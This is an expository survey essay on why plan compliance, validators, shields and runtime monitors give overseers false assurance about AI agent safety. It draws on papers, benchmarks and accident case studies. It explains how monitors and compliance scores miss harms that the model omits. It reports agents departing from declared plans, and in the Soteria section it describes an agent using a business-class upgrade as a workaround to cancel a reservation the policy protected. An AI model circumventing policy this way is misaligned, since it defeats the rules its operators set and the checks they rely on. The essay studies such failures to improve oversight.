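| Shields | Actions that are too risky in the safety model | Everything else | Observations map to the right safety states, and the safety model keeps every feature relevant to the property |

Several groups have tried to relax the last of these assumptions by learning the safety model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimate of the model during training. In most of its test environments, this led to about as many safety violations as an "oracle" shield. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) put an interval around each unknown probability and build a shield that holds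 for the worst case within the intervals. In their experiments, this kept the agent above the required level of safety, while shields that relied on single best estimates often fell short when samples were few.

Both methods correct wrong numbers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a formula over a fixed list of propositions. Taking 20,000 samples instead of 10 narrows the intervals but does not add a proposition about the rug. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise treats safety with an adapted model as provable only if the model is formally guaranteed to be accurate.

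### How harm survives among permitted actions

Suppose a designer trains a skill only to reach its subgoal, with a reward for success that shrinks the longer the skill takes. The skill will then learn to take the quickest route, even if a slower one would protect a variable that the plan omits. If the variable doesn't affect speed, training won't favor any particular value of it.

*Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) shows this with a household robot that has to pick up a key, recharge its battery, open a door and reach a spot behind it. The person who wrote the planning model didn't know that the battery was too small for the whole trip, so the model doesn't represent charge. A robot using a skill trained to open the door goes directly there without recharging. It opens the door and achieves the subgoal,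 but has no power left. In another version, the writer thought that any key would work, and the robot picked up the nearest one, which was the wrong one. Two methods that learned a single skill per planned step failed in all the test environments.

Their remedy is to learn several skills for each subgoal and reward them for ending in different states. For example, one skill might open the door and end with an empty battery, while another ends with a full one. A controller then tries combinations of skills and keeps those that reach the final goal. This method solved all the tasks with high success rates, even though the planning models remained incomplete.

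The remedy works for the battery because the controller is rewarded for reaching the final spot, and only a charged robot gets there. In the rug example, one skill brings the box to A4 over the rug and another brings it there by the clean route. If the agent's low-level state includes dirt, the diversity reward may well produce both skills, which is useful. But both reach the goal, so the controller earns the same reward from each and isn't trained to prefer the clean one. The remedy therefore recovers only the omitted variables that hinder the task.

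*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses an office grid with some cells that the robot should not step on. Users set tasks with high-level facts such as *delivered-coffee* and *at-office*, none of which describes the forbidden cells. It is a theorem that if the only reward comes from reaching the goal and later rewards count for less, the best policy minimises the expected number of steps, provided that some policy is sure to reach the goal. A perfect learner will therefore take a shortest route even if it crosses a forbidden cell.

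### Detours and precautions that restriction forbids

Restriction can also make an agent less safe. Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot sets μ to 1.4. The limit is now 5.6 moves, and only the plan across the rug fits. Even with a camera that recognises rugs and a penalty of 1,000 for dirtying one, the robot would behave the same way, because it has only one permitted action at each point on the route, and the second action pushes the box onto the rug.

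The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the DARLING grid, where the restricted agent is limited to 53 cells. If something dangerous appeared on all the permitted routes, an unrestricted agent could learn to go around it through the other 347 cells, but the restricted agent could do so only if the danger changed a fluent in the model. When an action puts the agent in a state for which the partial policy has no action, the planner makes new plans from that state and adds them to the permitted set. But if no fluent represents the hazard, the agent remains in the model state the planner predicted, so the planner does not replan.

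The filter also rules out precautions against variables the model omits, because in the model they are as unnecessary to the goal as vandalism. Suppose the robot's model includes an action for laying a protective sheet over A2 and A3. A plan that lays the sheet and then makes the four moves has five actions, which is within the limit for μ = 1.5. But the plan is still valid without the first action, so the filter discards it, just as it would if the extra action were *paintwall*. The same would happen to a plan that included sounding a horn before reversing or waiting for someone to step aside, if the goal and the preconditions didn't require it.

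Plan-following rewards are less restrictive here, because they reduce the agent's bonuses for a detour instead of forbidding it. With λ = 1 and 100 steps allowed, a ten-step detour before the first of three planned states reduces the later bonuses by 0.3 in total, ignoring discounting. The agent will make the detour if the environment's own reward penalises the hazard by more than 0.3. If that reward doesn't penalise the hazard at all, the agent won't make even a one-step detour, because it would lower the total reward.

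### When an omission becomes costly

It might seem that leaving one feature out of many would usually cost little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this is false. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot optimises an objective that mentions only some of them. The result depends on these conditions:

- The person's utility increases with every attribute, and the robot's objective increases with every attribute that it mentions.
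- The attributes compete for limited resources. Once the resources are used up, more of one means less of another.
- The set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.
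- The robot keeps optimising until its objective is as high as it can go.

Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. While any unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by giving up a little of that attribute and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. It therefore doesn't finish optimising until every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum.

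One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others drop to zero and the total ends at about 14. The total rises at first, so the early results look encouraging.

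The theorem's conditions only partly hold for a plan-restricted agent. The competition for resources exists in the box-pushing task, because keeping the rug clean takes two extra moves, but not for a vase in a corner that no route passes. The condition about endless optimisation fails because the robot can't do better than four moves and stops once the box is in A4, so one run dirties at most one rug. The proof also relies on small, continuous trades, whereas a robot with a handful of permitted plans can only switch from one plan to another. The theorem thus gives no reason to expect unlimited damage from a robot that carries out short tasks. But a better learner is still more likely to find any permitted plan that saves steps by sacrificing something the reward leaves out.

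This partly supports restriction, since fewer permitted actions mean fewer such trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant while it optimises the rest. A plan restriction keeps the agent's actions close to the plans but doesn't hold those attributes constant, and the rug still changes. Their other remedy is for a person to update the objective at regular intervals, and in their model this person sees the full state of the world each time. An overseer who has only a log of planned actions doesn't see that full state.

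### When real costs reach the reward

Defenders of plan restriction can fairly reply that the domain model only has to supply a reasonable set of options. If the reward reflects the harm each plan actually does, the agent can learn which of the permitted plans does the least, even though the model does not distinguish between them.

The DARLING grid was built to test a similar case. Moving onto the cells along a wall cost 4 or 2.65, while other cells cost 1, and the planning model contained none of these costs. The shortest plan ran along the wall. The restricted agent nevertheless learned to take a longer route with a lower total cost while the door was usually closed, and it later switched to the door route when the door was open often enough to make that route better. A theorem by Illanes and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. If every step has a cost, and stepping on a forbidden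 cell costs 10 instead of 1, the best policy minimises the expected total cost, again provided that some policy is sure to reach the goal. This result requires no high-level fact about the forbidden cells.

In the box-pushing task with μ = 1.5, the six-move route is better if the total penalty for dirtying the rug is more than 2. In that case, restricting the agent to planned actions helps, because an agent with fewer options needs fewer trials to learn which route is better and so dirties the rug less often.

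The reply is correct, but only if the less harmful plan is among the permitted ones, which depends on μ, and the agent's state distinguishes harmful situations from harmless ones. In the DARLING grid, one version of the agent estimated the value of neighbouring cells together, which blurred the difference between the two sides of the wall, and it most often took a route slightly worse than the best one. A version that stored a separate value for every state found the best route. This blurring is much worse if rugs move from day to day and the robot's state doesn't include them, as in the experiments on learning penalties from feedback.

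The agent must also cause harm before it can learn to avoid it, and may keep causing harm afterwards. Leonetti and colleagues had their office robot take a random permitted action 20% of the time so that it would notice when the building changed. Suppose a box-pushing robot did the same. At A1, B2 and B3 on the clean route, it has two permitted pushes, one of which leads onto the rug. It would choose that push with probability 0.1 at each point, so it would dirty the rug in about 27% of runs even after learning the clean route perfectly.

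Most importantly, the reward has to measure the harm. Time, energy use and collisions are fairly easy to include in a robot's reward, because the robot has sensors for them. Dirt on a rug or an interruption to someone's work is included only if a designer thought of it. In the DARLING grid, the researchers knew about the penalized cells and deliberately left them out of the model while keeping them in the reward. In an ordinary project, the same people often write both the model and the reward, and if they didn't think of a variable for one, they probably didn't think of it for the other.

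## How compliance is scored and what the score leaves out

Unlike plan-restricted agents, most agents built on language models can depart from their plans. The plan is usually a paragraph in the model's instructions, and the model chooses what to do next at each step. To check whether such an agent followed its plan, an overseer has to compare the plan with the log, and doing this for thousands of logs requires a score.

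### From a log to a number

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, devised a score for agents that repair software. Their agents run in SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The standard plan has four phases:

- **Navigation (N):** find and read the files that the bug report concerns.
- **Reproduction (R):** write a new test that fails because of the bug.
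- **Patch (P):** edit the application's code.
- **Validation (V):** run the new test again, and write others, to check the edit.

A script labels every action in the log. Opening a file gets the label N, and any edit to the application's code gets P. Writing or running a new test gets R before the first edit and V after it. Running the project's existing tests gets its own label because the standard plan doesn't include that step.

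Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and L the set of labels in the log. Three fractions then compare the two:

- **Phase coverage** is |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Phase order** takes the step at which each phase first occurs, lists these steps in the order of the plan, and finds the longest increasing subsequence. Its length divided by |Φ| is the score.
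- **Phase fidelity** is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|, which falls with every kind of action that the plan doesn't mention.

Plan compliance is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Two example runs received different compliance scores, though neither patch fixed its bug. In the first, the agent wrote and reworked a reproduction test (R) in steps 1 to 4, read the code (N) in steps 5 to 7, edited it (P) at step 8 and began validation (V) at step 10. The phases N, R, P and V therefore first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three of these four numbers (for example, 1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, and compliance is (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. In the second run, the agent read the code, edited it and submitted the result without any test. Coverage and order are both 1/2, and compliance is about 0.63.

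The labels are reliable, but they record only what kind of action the agent took. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the script's answers, and agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### A perfect score for a harmful edit

Suppose a company's shared code library has a function that writes the fourth of March as 03/04/2026, and a customer complains that Europeans read this as the third of April. An agent given the standard plan opens the right file, writes a test that expects 2026-03-04, and runs it. The test fails. The agent edits the function and reruns the test, which passes. It has completed all four phases in the planned order and done nothing else, so compliance is 1.

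The company's billing service, whose code is in another project, uses the same function and can read only the old format, so it stops sending invoices after the next release.

The score leaves out what other services expect from the function. The labels would be the same if the billing service could read both formats, so the same-trace argument applies to any rule that uses only the labels. The full log is more informative here than in the rug case because it contains the text of the edit. An engineer who knew how billing worked could read that text and object, but the score doesn't use it.

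It also discards the results of tests. Running a new test after the patch counts as Validation whether the test passes or fails.

A more careful agent would score lower. If it took the same steps and then ran the project's existing tests, one of which checks the date format that other services rely on, running the tests would add a fifth label. Fidelity would fall to 4/5 and compliance to about 0.93, even though only this agent has a chance of noticing the problem. In the study, the models GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran existing tests without being told to, and their fidelity scores fell. Liu and colleagues consider the habit useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete. Unlike the filter in DARLING, the score doesn't rule out such precautions, but an organisation that rewarded high scores would discourage them.

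### Compliance and success

The study covers 21,120 runs of four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on real bug reports from two benchmarks. Each model worked under eight settings: no plan, the standard plan, the standard plan with a reminder every five steps, and five altered plans that omitted reproduction, omitted validation, added existing tests, added a final summary, or moved patching before reproduction.

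All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and reminders raised the number further. Successful runs were more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but there was no significant difference for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant, though that could be chance. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the whole plan on hard ones, so its high compliance scores partly reflect the difficulty of the bugs.

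Even a consistently high compliance score may be a poor guide to whether a particular run fixed the bug. With reminders, Devstral-small averaged 0.92 on the bugs it fixed and 0.91 on those it didn't. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was much wider, 0.71 against 0.42. Success in these benchmarks means that the patch resolved the reported issue. The study didn't measure whether patches damaged anything elsewhere.

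A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. When they have no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduce a bug without being told to. When given a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase, they did so less often and fixed fewer bugs, even though they covered the remaining phases almost perfectly and in the right order.

Bad planning did not cause all of the damage, however. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 349 runs under the plan without reproduction and in 413 runs under the plan with a summary at the end, even though a summary should hardly affect the repair. Its collapse in those settings is stronger evidence of the model's fragility than of which phases a plan needs.

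Complying well with a plan can also hinder an agent. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. There were 31 such fixes in all, after the researchers excluded results that varied between repeated runs. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass it. Some of the fixes without a plan may have come from memory, since the models might have seen these bugs in training. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal for monitoring and training agents, but advise against maximising it.

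### Plans that agents write for themselves

Many agents write their own plan before starting, and an overseer may approve it expecting the agent to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, software repair and two sets of web-browsing tasks. The agent declared a plan and then received it as part of its instructions, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program counted the plan as preserved if it could match every checkable step to the agent's actions in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between.

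The agents usually failed this test. The headline figure is that they preserved the plan in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, and one model did so in only 12% of runs on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, they preserved it in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents did worst on long plans. In the household simulation, Google's Gemma-4-26B preserved about half of the plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

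An approved plan is weak evidence of what an agent will do. Even when an agent follows the plan, that isn't strong evidence of safety, because the scoring program ignores anything the agent does between the planned steps. An agent could delete a folder between steps three and four and still pass.

Oota and colleagues then built separate programs that forced the agent to keep to the structure of its plan. Success rose from 48% to 92% in the household simulation and from 36% to 44% on software repair. They reasonably didn't score these runs for order, since the program guaranteed it. A program that enforces a plan produces perfect compliance even when the plan is bad, so a perfect score is not evidence of a good plan. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can faithfully execute a plan that suits its task poorly, and their models did not reliably choose the most effective kind of plan.

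### Proving that a plan obeys the rules

A better approach would be to check a plan against rules about harm. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, do this for agents that use software tools, such as an airline's booking system. There are two sorts of rule. A tool contract states what a tool needs before a call and what it guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might need a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification is a logical formula about the whole sequence of calls. One of the airline's rules is that nobody may cancel a reservation after flying part of it, and the formula reads roughly as follows:

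for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none.

The system, Soteria, works in four stages:

1. A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the company's policy and the tools' documentation. People then correct the drafts and go through the policy clause by clause, looking for rules about changes to data that the formulas miss.
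2. For each task, a language model writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than a day old, otherwise refuse".
3. Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs about software, tries to prove that on every path through the plan each call meets its tool's requirements, the plan never gets stuck, and every formula holds. If the proof fails, the planner gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times.
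4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. It also compares each tool's result with the contract's guarantee and stops the run if they disagree.

For example, one plan was to look up a reservation, work out its age and cancel it if it was recent enough. Dafny rejected this plan before any tool ran, because no path included the check for whether any flights had already been flown.

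He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computer tasks. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, 100% of the tasks conformed to the rules. The table gives the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent both completed correctly and carried out within the rules.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
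|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 35.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 56.1% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

These rates are higher than those of every alternative tested. Opus 4.6 with no safeguards, for instance, completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. The advantage was less clear when the airline tests were repeated five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a proved plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

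The 100% conformance is less informative than it looks, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations. With the proofs but no monitor, conformance on the airline tasks was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and below 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, because some proofs were incomplete and the models sometimes deviated from their plans. An agent can also conform without accomplishing anything, since a formula that begins "for every call that cancels a reservation" is true if the agent never cancels one.

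#### Rules that nobody wrote down

Soteria's rules concern refunds, cancellations and deleted files, so conformance to them is much better evidence about harm than a sequence of phase labels, but only about the harms the rules cover. The three benchmarks have 98 formulas in total, and He and colleagues report that while auditing their results they corrected some and added others that were missing. The audit was good practice, but it also showed that a careful reading of the policy had left gaps. An agent that broke a missing rule would have been scored as fully conformant until somebody added that rule.

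A formula can also exist but be too narrow. The airline allows business-class reservations to be cancelled. In a run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The agent had also skipped the check for flown flights, and Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation for that reason. If the agent had run that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, it would have satisfied both cancellation formulas, because they refer to the cabin class on record and not to how the reservation came to be in that class.

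The proof also assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. Comparing results with guarantees catches some errors, such as a cancellation tool that returns a reservation still marked as active, but it can't catch an effect that the contract omits. Suppose that cancelling a parent's reservation also releases the seat held for a child on a linked booking, but the contract guarantees only that the parent's reservation is cancelled. Dafny proves the plan, the monitor allows the call, and the result matches the contract, even though the child has lost the seat.

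### When the planning model is wrong

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They found that blocking individual unsafe actions isn't enough to ensure that an agent completes a task safely, because the agent may fail the task or find another unsafe route. They also warn that verifying a plan against a PDDL model with the wrong preconditions and effects "provides false assurance rather than genuine safety guarantees".

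The warning is sound, but the numbers behind it should be read with care. The survey reports that language models wrote syntactically valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but semantically correct PDDL only 24.8% of the time. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) obtained those figures by testing GPT-4o, now an old model. Another 2024 model, which the same researchers trained specially for the task, reached 34.2%.

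Planetarium is a benchmark that tests whether language models can turn English descriptions into PDDL task files. A program represents the initial state and goal in each file as graphs of objects and facts. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true whenever the goal is, then checks whether the graphs match those of a reference answer. This catches errors that a planner can't. If someone asks for block A on top of block B and the file specifies B on top of A, a planner will find a plan and a validator will approve it. GPT-4o's files were solvable 94.4% of the time, but only about a quarter matched the reference, so about seven in ten could be solved but described the wrong problem.

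But the test gives the model the domain file, which contains the preconditions and effects, and asks only for the initial state and the goal. So the figures don't measure the errors the survey warns about. Many of GPT-4o's mistakes were also largely matters of form. It kept adding object types to domains that have none, and its accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

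Newer models do far better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 problems from Planetarium. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.7% right at the first attempt, Gemma 4 31B 61.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 58.0% and Qwen3-Coder 30B 15.2%. The paper also reports that in one of the benchmark's three domains, half the descriptions didn't match the reference answers. This made 58 of the 300 problems impossible to get right, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of the other 242. The defect can't explain GPT-4o's result, because it affects only about a fifth of the full test set.

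So the best models now score almost perfectly on this test, which covers three textbook domains. The errors that weaker models still make are hard to notice. Vaccarino and colleagues sent files back for repair whenever the planning software reported an error, but this did not improve accuracy on Planetarium because nearly all the wrong files ran without one. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to review its own work lowered its accuracy to 70.3%. The researchers' own method uses fixed rules to compare the file with the description, for instance by counting the objects in each, and it introduced few new errors. They acknowledge that its main weakness is failing to catch files that leave out part of the problem but still run.

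#### Testing the preconditions and effects

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, come closer to what the survey warns about. They had language models write domain files for 30 kinds of drone task, such as delivery and inspection, from descriptions that could leave out some preconditions and effects. With their best method, a planner could solve 95.19% of the problems in the generated domains. They stress that this doesn't show that a drone could carry out the plans, so they also validated plans from the generated domain in a correct domain written beforehand, and tried plans from the correct domain in the generated one.

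The correct plans worked in the generated domains more often than the generated plans worked in the correct domains. Missing preconditions in the generated domains would produce this pattern. With fewer conditions to meet, nearly every correct plan would still work, but so would plans that skip a necessary step, such as recharging. Huang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and wrong effects in the domain files could also contribute.

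Other benchmarks cover only parts of the process. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), Text2World evaluates generated domain files but doesn't check whether the resulting plans can be carried out. *PDDLCoder* introduces a benchmark that withholds the preconditions and effects and does check the plans. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, training mainly improved solvability. Before training, one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote valid syntax 76.3% of the time, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those valid files. Training raised the solvable share to about 80%.

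All of these tests need a reference to compare with, either a correct file or a correct domain, and a person wrote the reference or the program that generated it. In the box-pushing task, the reference would leave out the rug, and a language model that reproduced it exactly would score 100%.

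## Why overseers read compliance as evidence of safety

Suppose the safety manager with forty robots receives a validator's report that passes every plan, and a month of logs in which every action matches its plan. The manager concludes that the month was safe. Written out, the reasoning goes:

1. According to the domain model, the plan reaches its goal and breaks no stated rule.
2. The agent followed the plan.
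3. Therefore the plan did no harm.

In the rug example, the first two statements are true and the third is false. The argument also needs the premise that the domain model contains every variable relevant to harm. The model must predict those variables correctly and the rules must exclude their harmful values, but an overseer can at least ask about both requirements for any variable in the model.

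The missing premise is easy to overlook because nobody produces a document for it. The validator prints a result and the comparison with the log gives a score, so the manager's file looks complete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. An overseer who works from records sees the first two premises confirmed every month.

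### What compliance removes and what it leaves

Suppose that a robot's departures from its plan cause harm in 4% of runs, for example when it strays into a shelf, and that effects omitted from its model cause harm in 2%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of harm in a run is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or 5.92%. If the robot always follows its plan, only the second risk remains, and the chance of harm falls to 2%. An overseer has false assurance if they believe that perfect compliance reduces it to zero.

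A manager who introduces strict compliance will therefore see about two thirds of the harm disappear, which makes the belief more tempting. The harm that disappears is also the kind that is visible in the logs. Before the change, 4 of every 5.92 harmful runs involved a harmful departure from the plan. Afterwards, the logs of harmful runs show no departures at all.

The second risk may not stay at 2%. A planner picks the shortest route, which in the box-pushing task crosses the rug, whereas a robot that strayed would sometimes miss it. Suppose omitted effects cause harm in 7% of runs on the planned route. Perfect compliance then gives a 7% chance of harm, which is worse than the 5.92% for the robot that strays. In general, if *p* is the risk from departures, *q* the risk from omitted effects when the robot strays, and *r* the risk from omitted effects on the planned route, compliance reduces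 harm only if

r < p + q − pq.

The compliance score is 1 whether *r* is 2% or 7%. By the same-trace argument, it may be impossible to tell from the log which value is correct.

### Probative blindness

Organisations make the same mistake without any planning software. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, start from the observation that a safety activity can do three jobs: make a system safer, find out how safe it is, or demonstrate its safety to other people. Regulators typically assume that an activity able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. When that assumption fails, the activity is probatively blind. It gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The definition has three elements:

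- Someone carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
- People intend or believe that the activity will provide new information about safety.
- The organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result.

The last element also covers a good test of a safe system, since such a test leaves beliefs unchanged too. Rae and Alexander chose not to require that the belief be false, because people can usually tell whether it was only in hindsight. For their case studies, they did add the condition that the accident documents link the activity to something that helped cause the accident.

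They studied four cases: the battery failures on Boeing's 787 in 2013, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the deaths of workers in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. For each, they listed every safety activity mentioned in the official reports and supporting documents. They then considered four other explanations for each activity: nobody had performed it, it had changed beliefs but nobody acted effectively, it was never meant to reveal anything, or it had no bearing on the accident. If none of these applied, they classed the activity as probatively blind. They then coded the passages about these activities to look for common mechanisms and causes.

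#### The Boeing 787 batteries

In November 2006 GS Yuasa, which made the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. The test used a development unit instead of the final design, did not fully reproduce the installation in the aircraft, and was not run at the battery's maximum operating temperature.

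Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis in a safety assessment that put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke at less than once in ten billion flight hours. Reviewers at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration did not find the problem. The analysis was based on the assumption that a fault could not spread between cells, without labeling it as one, so a reviewer could check the calculations carefully and never come across the assumption.

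On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In both cases a short circuit in one cell had spread to its neighbours. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total. At the rate estimated in the safety assessment, the chance of even one such event in that time was about 1 in 190,000.

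GS Yuasa had also scanned every battery for debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect, so a battery with wrinkles would have looked the same as one without them.

Rae and Alexander chose accidents whose official accounts already emphasised beliefs about safety, and they present their conclusions about causes as cautious hypotheses. The cases show that experienced organisations can read compliance as evidence of safety, but not how often they do.

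#### Whether a compliance audit fits

The manager's comparison of this month's logs with their plans is a specific activity, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on its purpose. An engineer who runs the comparison to find faulty robots isn't trying to learn about rugs, so Rae and Alexander would exclude it because it was never intended to be probative. A manager who puts the score in a safety report intends it as information about safety, which meets the second condition.

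The answer on the third condition differs between the two risks. If the audit found departures, the manager would stop believing that the robots behave, so the audit is informative about the 4% risk. But no audit result could change a belief about omitted effects. The audit becomes an instance of probative blindness when somebody takes a clean result to cover both risks.

The Australian case included audits of this sort. The government paid for insulation in private homes, and four people died in separate projects. In the programme's first months, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations. They were looking for fraud, so they prioritised paperwork, which could not show whether an installer had driven metal staples through foil near a live cable.

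Rae and Alexander list this shift from safety to compliance among seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. They say it happens because proving that someone carried out a safety activity is much easier than proving that the activity made anything safer. They also count 58 uses of "compliance" in the American report on the 787 fire, compared with 18 of "risk", and note that nearly all of the 58 refer to activities that were compliant beforehand and inadequate in hindsight. The count alone is weak evidence, since any report on a certified aircraft will discuss certification. More usefully, they suggest that organisations that have not had an accident ask how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. If years of compliance audits have never led anyone to revise a domain model, the audits probably provide no information about its gaps.

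### Approving a plan in the model's own words

Even a manager who knows the building, and so has knowledge that an audit lacks, can miss the problem when approving the plan before the run, because the plan is written in the model's vocabulary. To object to push(A1, A2), the manager would have to remember that this room has a rug, work out that it lies on A2, and raise the issue unprompted. The manager would probably react differently to "push the box across the rug", which describes the same movement, but the planner can't write that because the model has no term for the rug.

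The approver also judges the plan against a goal that may be incomplete. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a household robot for tea, expecting it to use good leaves. The robot uses the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. They call a stated goal G misaligned with the person's true goal G* if, in the robot's model, some sequence of actions reaches a state that contains all of G but not all of G*.

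To fix this, the robot has to ask about particular fluents, such as whether the person would mind tea made without water. Asking "are you sure that's all?" will not work, because people leave things out because of how they picture the task as well as because they forget. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water, since nobody imagines making it any other way.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method uses a plan from the user to choose these questions. The user suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it and taking the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but the method assumes it knows the user's mistaken picture of what robots can do, so it can simulate the plan in that picture. The user's true goal must be part of the resulting state. If the robot can bring about that whole state, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about one fluent at a time, starting with the most informative.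 It asked nothing in 13 of 25 benchmark problems, and averaged 29 of a possible 55 questions in the problem that needed the most. No people took part in the experiments; the researchers simulated the user's mistaken beliefs by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model.

The method assumes that the person and the robot share the same fluents, although Mechergui and Sreedharan expect that other techniques could relax this assumption. The box-pushing robot could ask whether the user minds it finishing in A4, but it cannot ask about dirt. The definition also cannot classify the stated goal as misaligned, because the user's true goal includes a clean rug, which no fluent describes.

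People can also approve a harmful plan because they are wrong about something the model gets right. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward function the supervisor considers correct will send the robot to the unsafe state. The paper uses this example to prove that there may be no single reward function that produces the desired behaviour under both the supervisor's beliefs and the robot's model.

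A supervisor who confused the switches would approve the dangerous plan and reject the safe one. Showing the supervisor the state the robot's model predicts for each plan would correct this mistake but would not help with the rug. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework allows the person's model to be a simplified version of the robot's, but in the rug case the robot's model is the simplified one.

### Experiments on approving agents' work

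*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans before an agent carries them out. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, and acted in a simulation. The four groups differed in whether participants could edit the assistant's plan, and in whether they approved and corrected each action or let the plan run automatically. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with any lower rating. The table gives the range across the four groups.

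| Task | Assistant's initial plan | Participants with calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11–27% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 11–21% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 80–97% |
| Booking return flights | Correct | 82–90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% |

Most participants evidently trusted whatever plan they had, and they were right when the plan was good. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. But higher risk should have made people warier, if anything.

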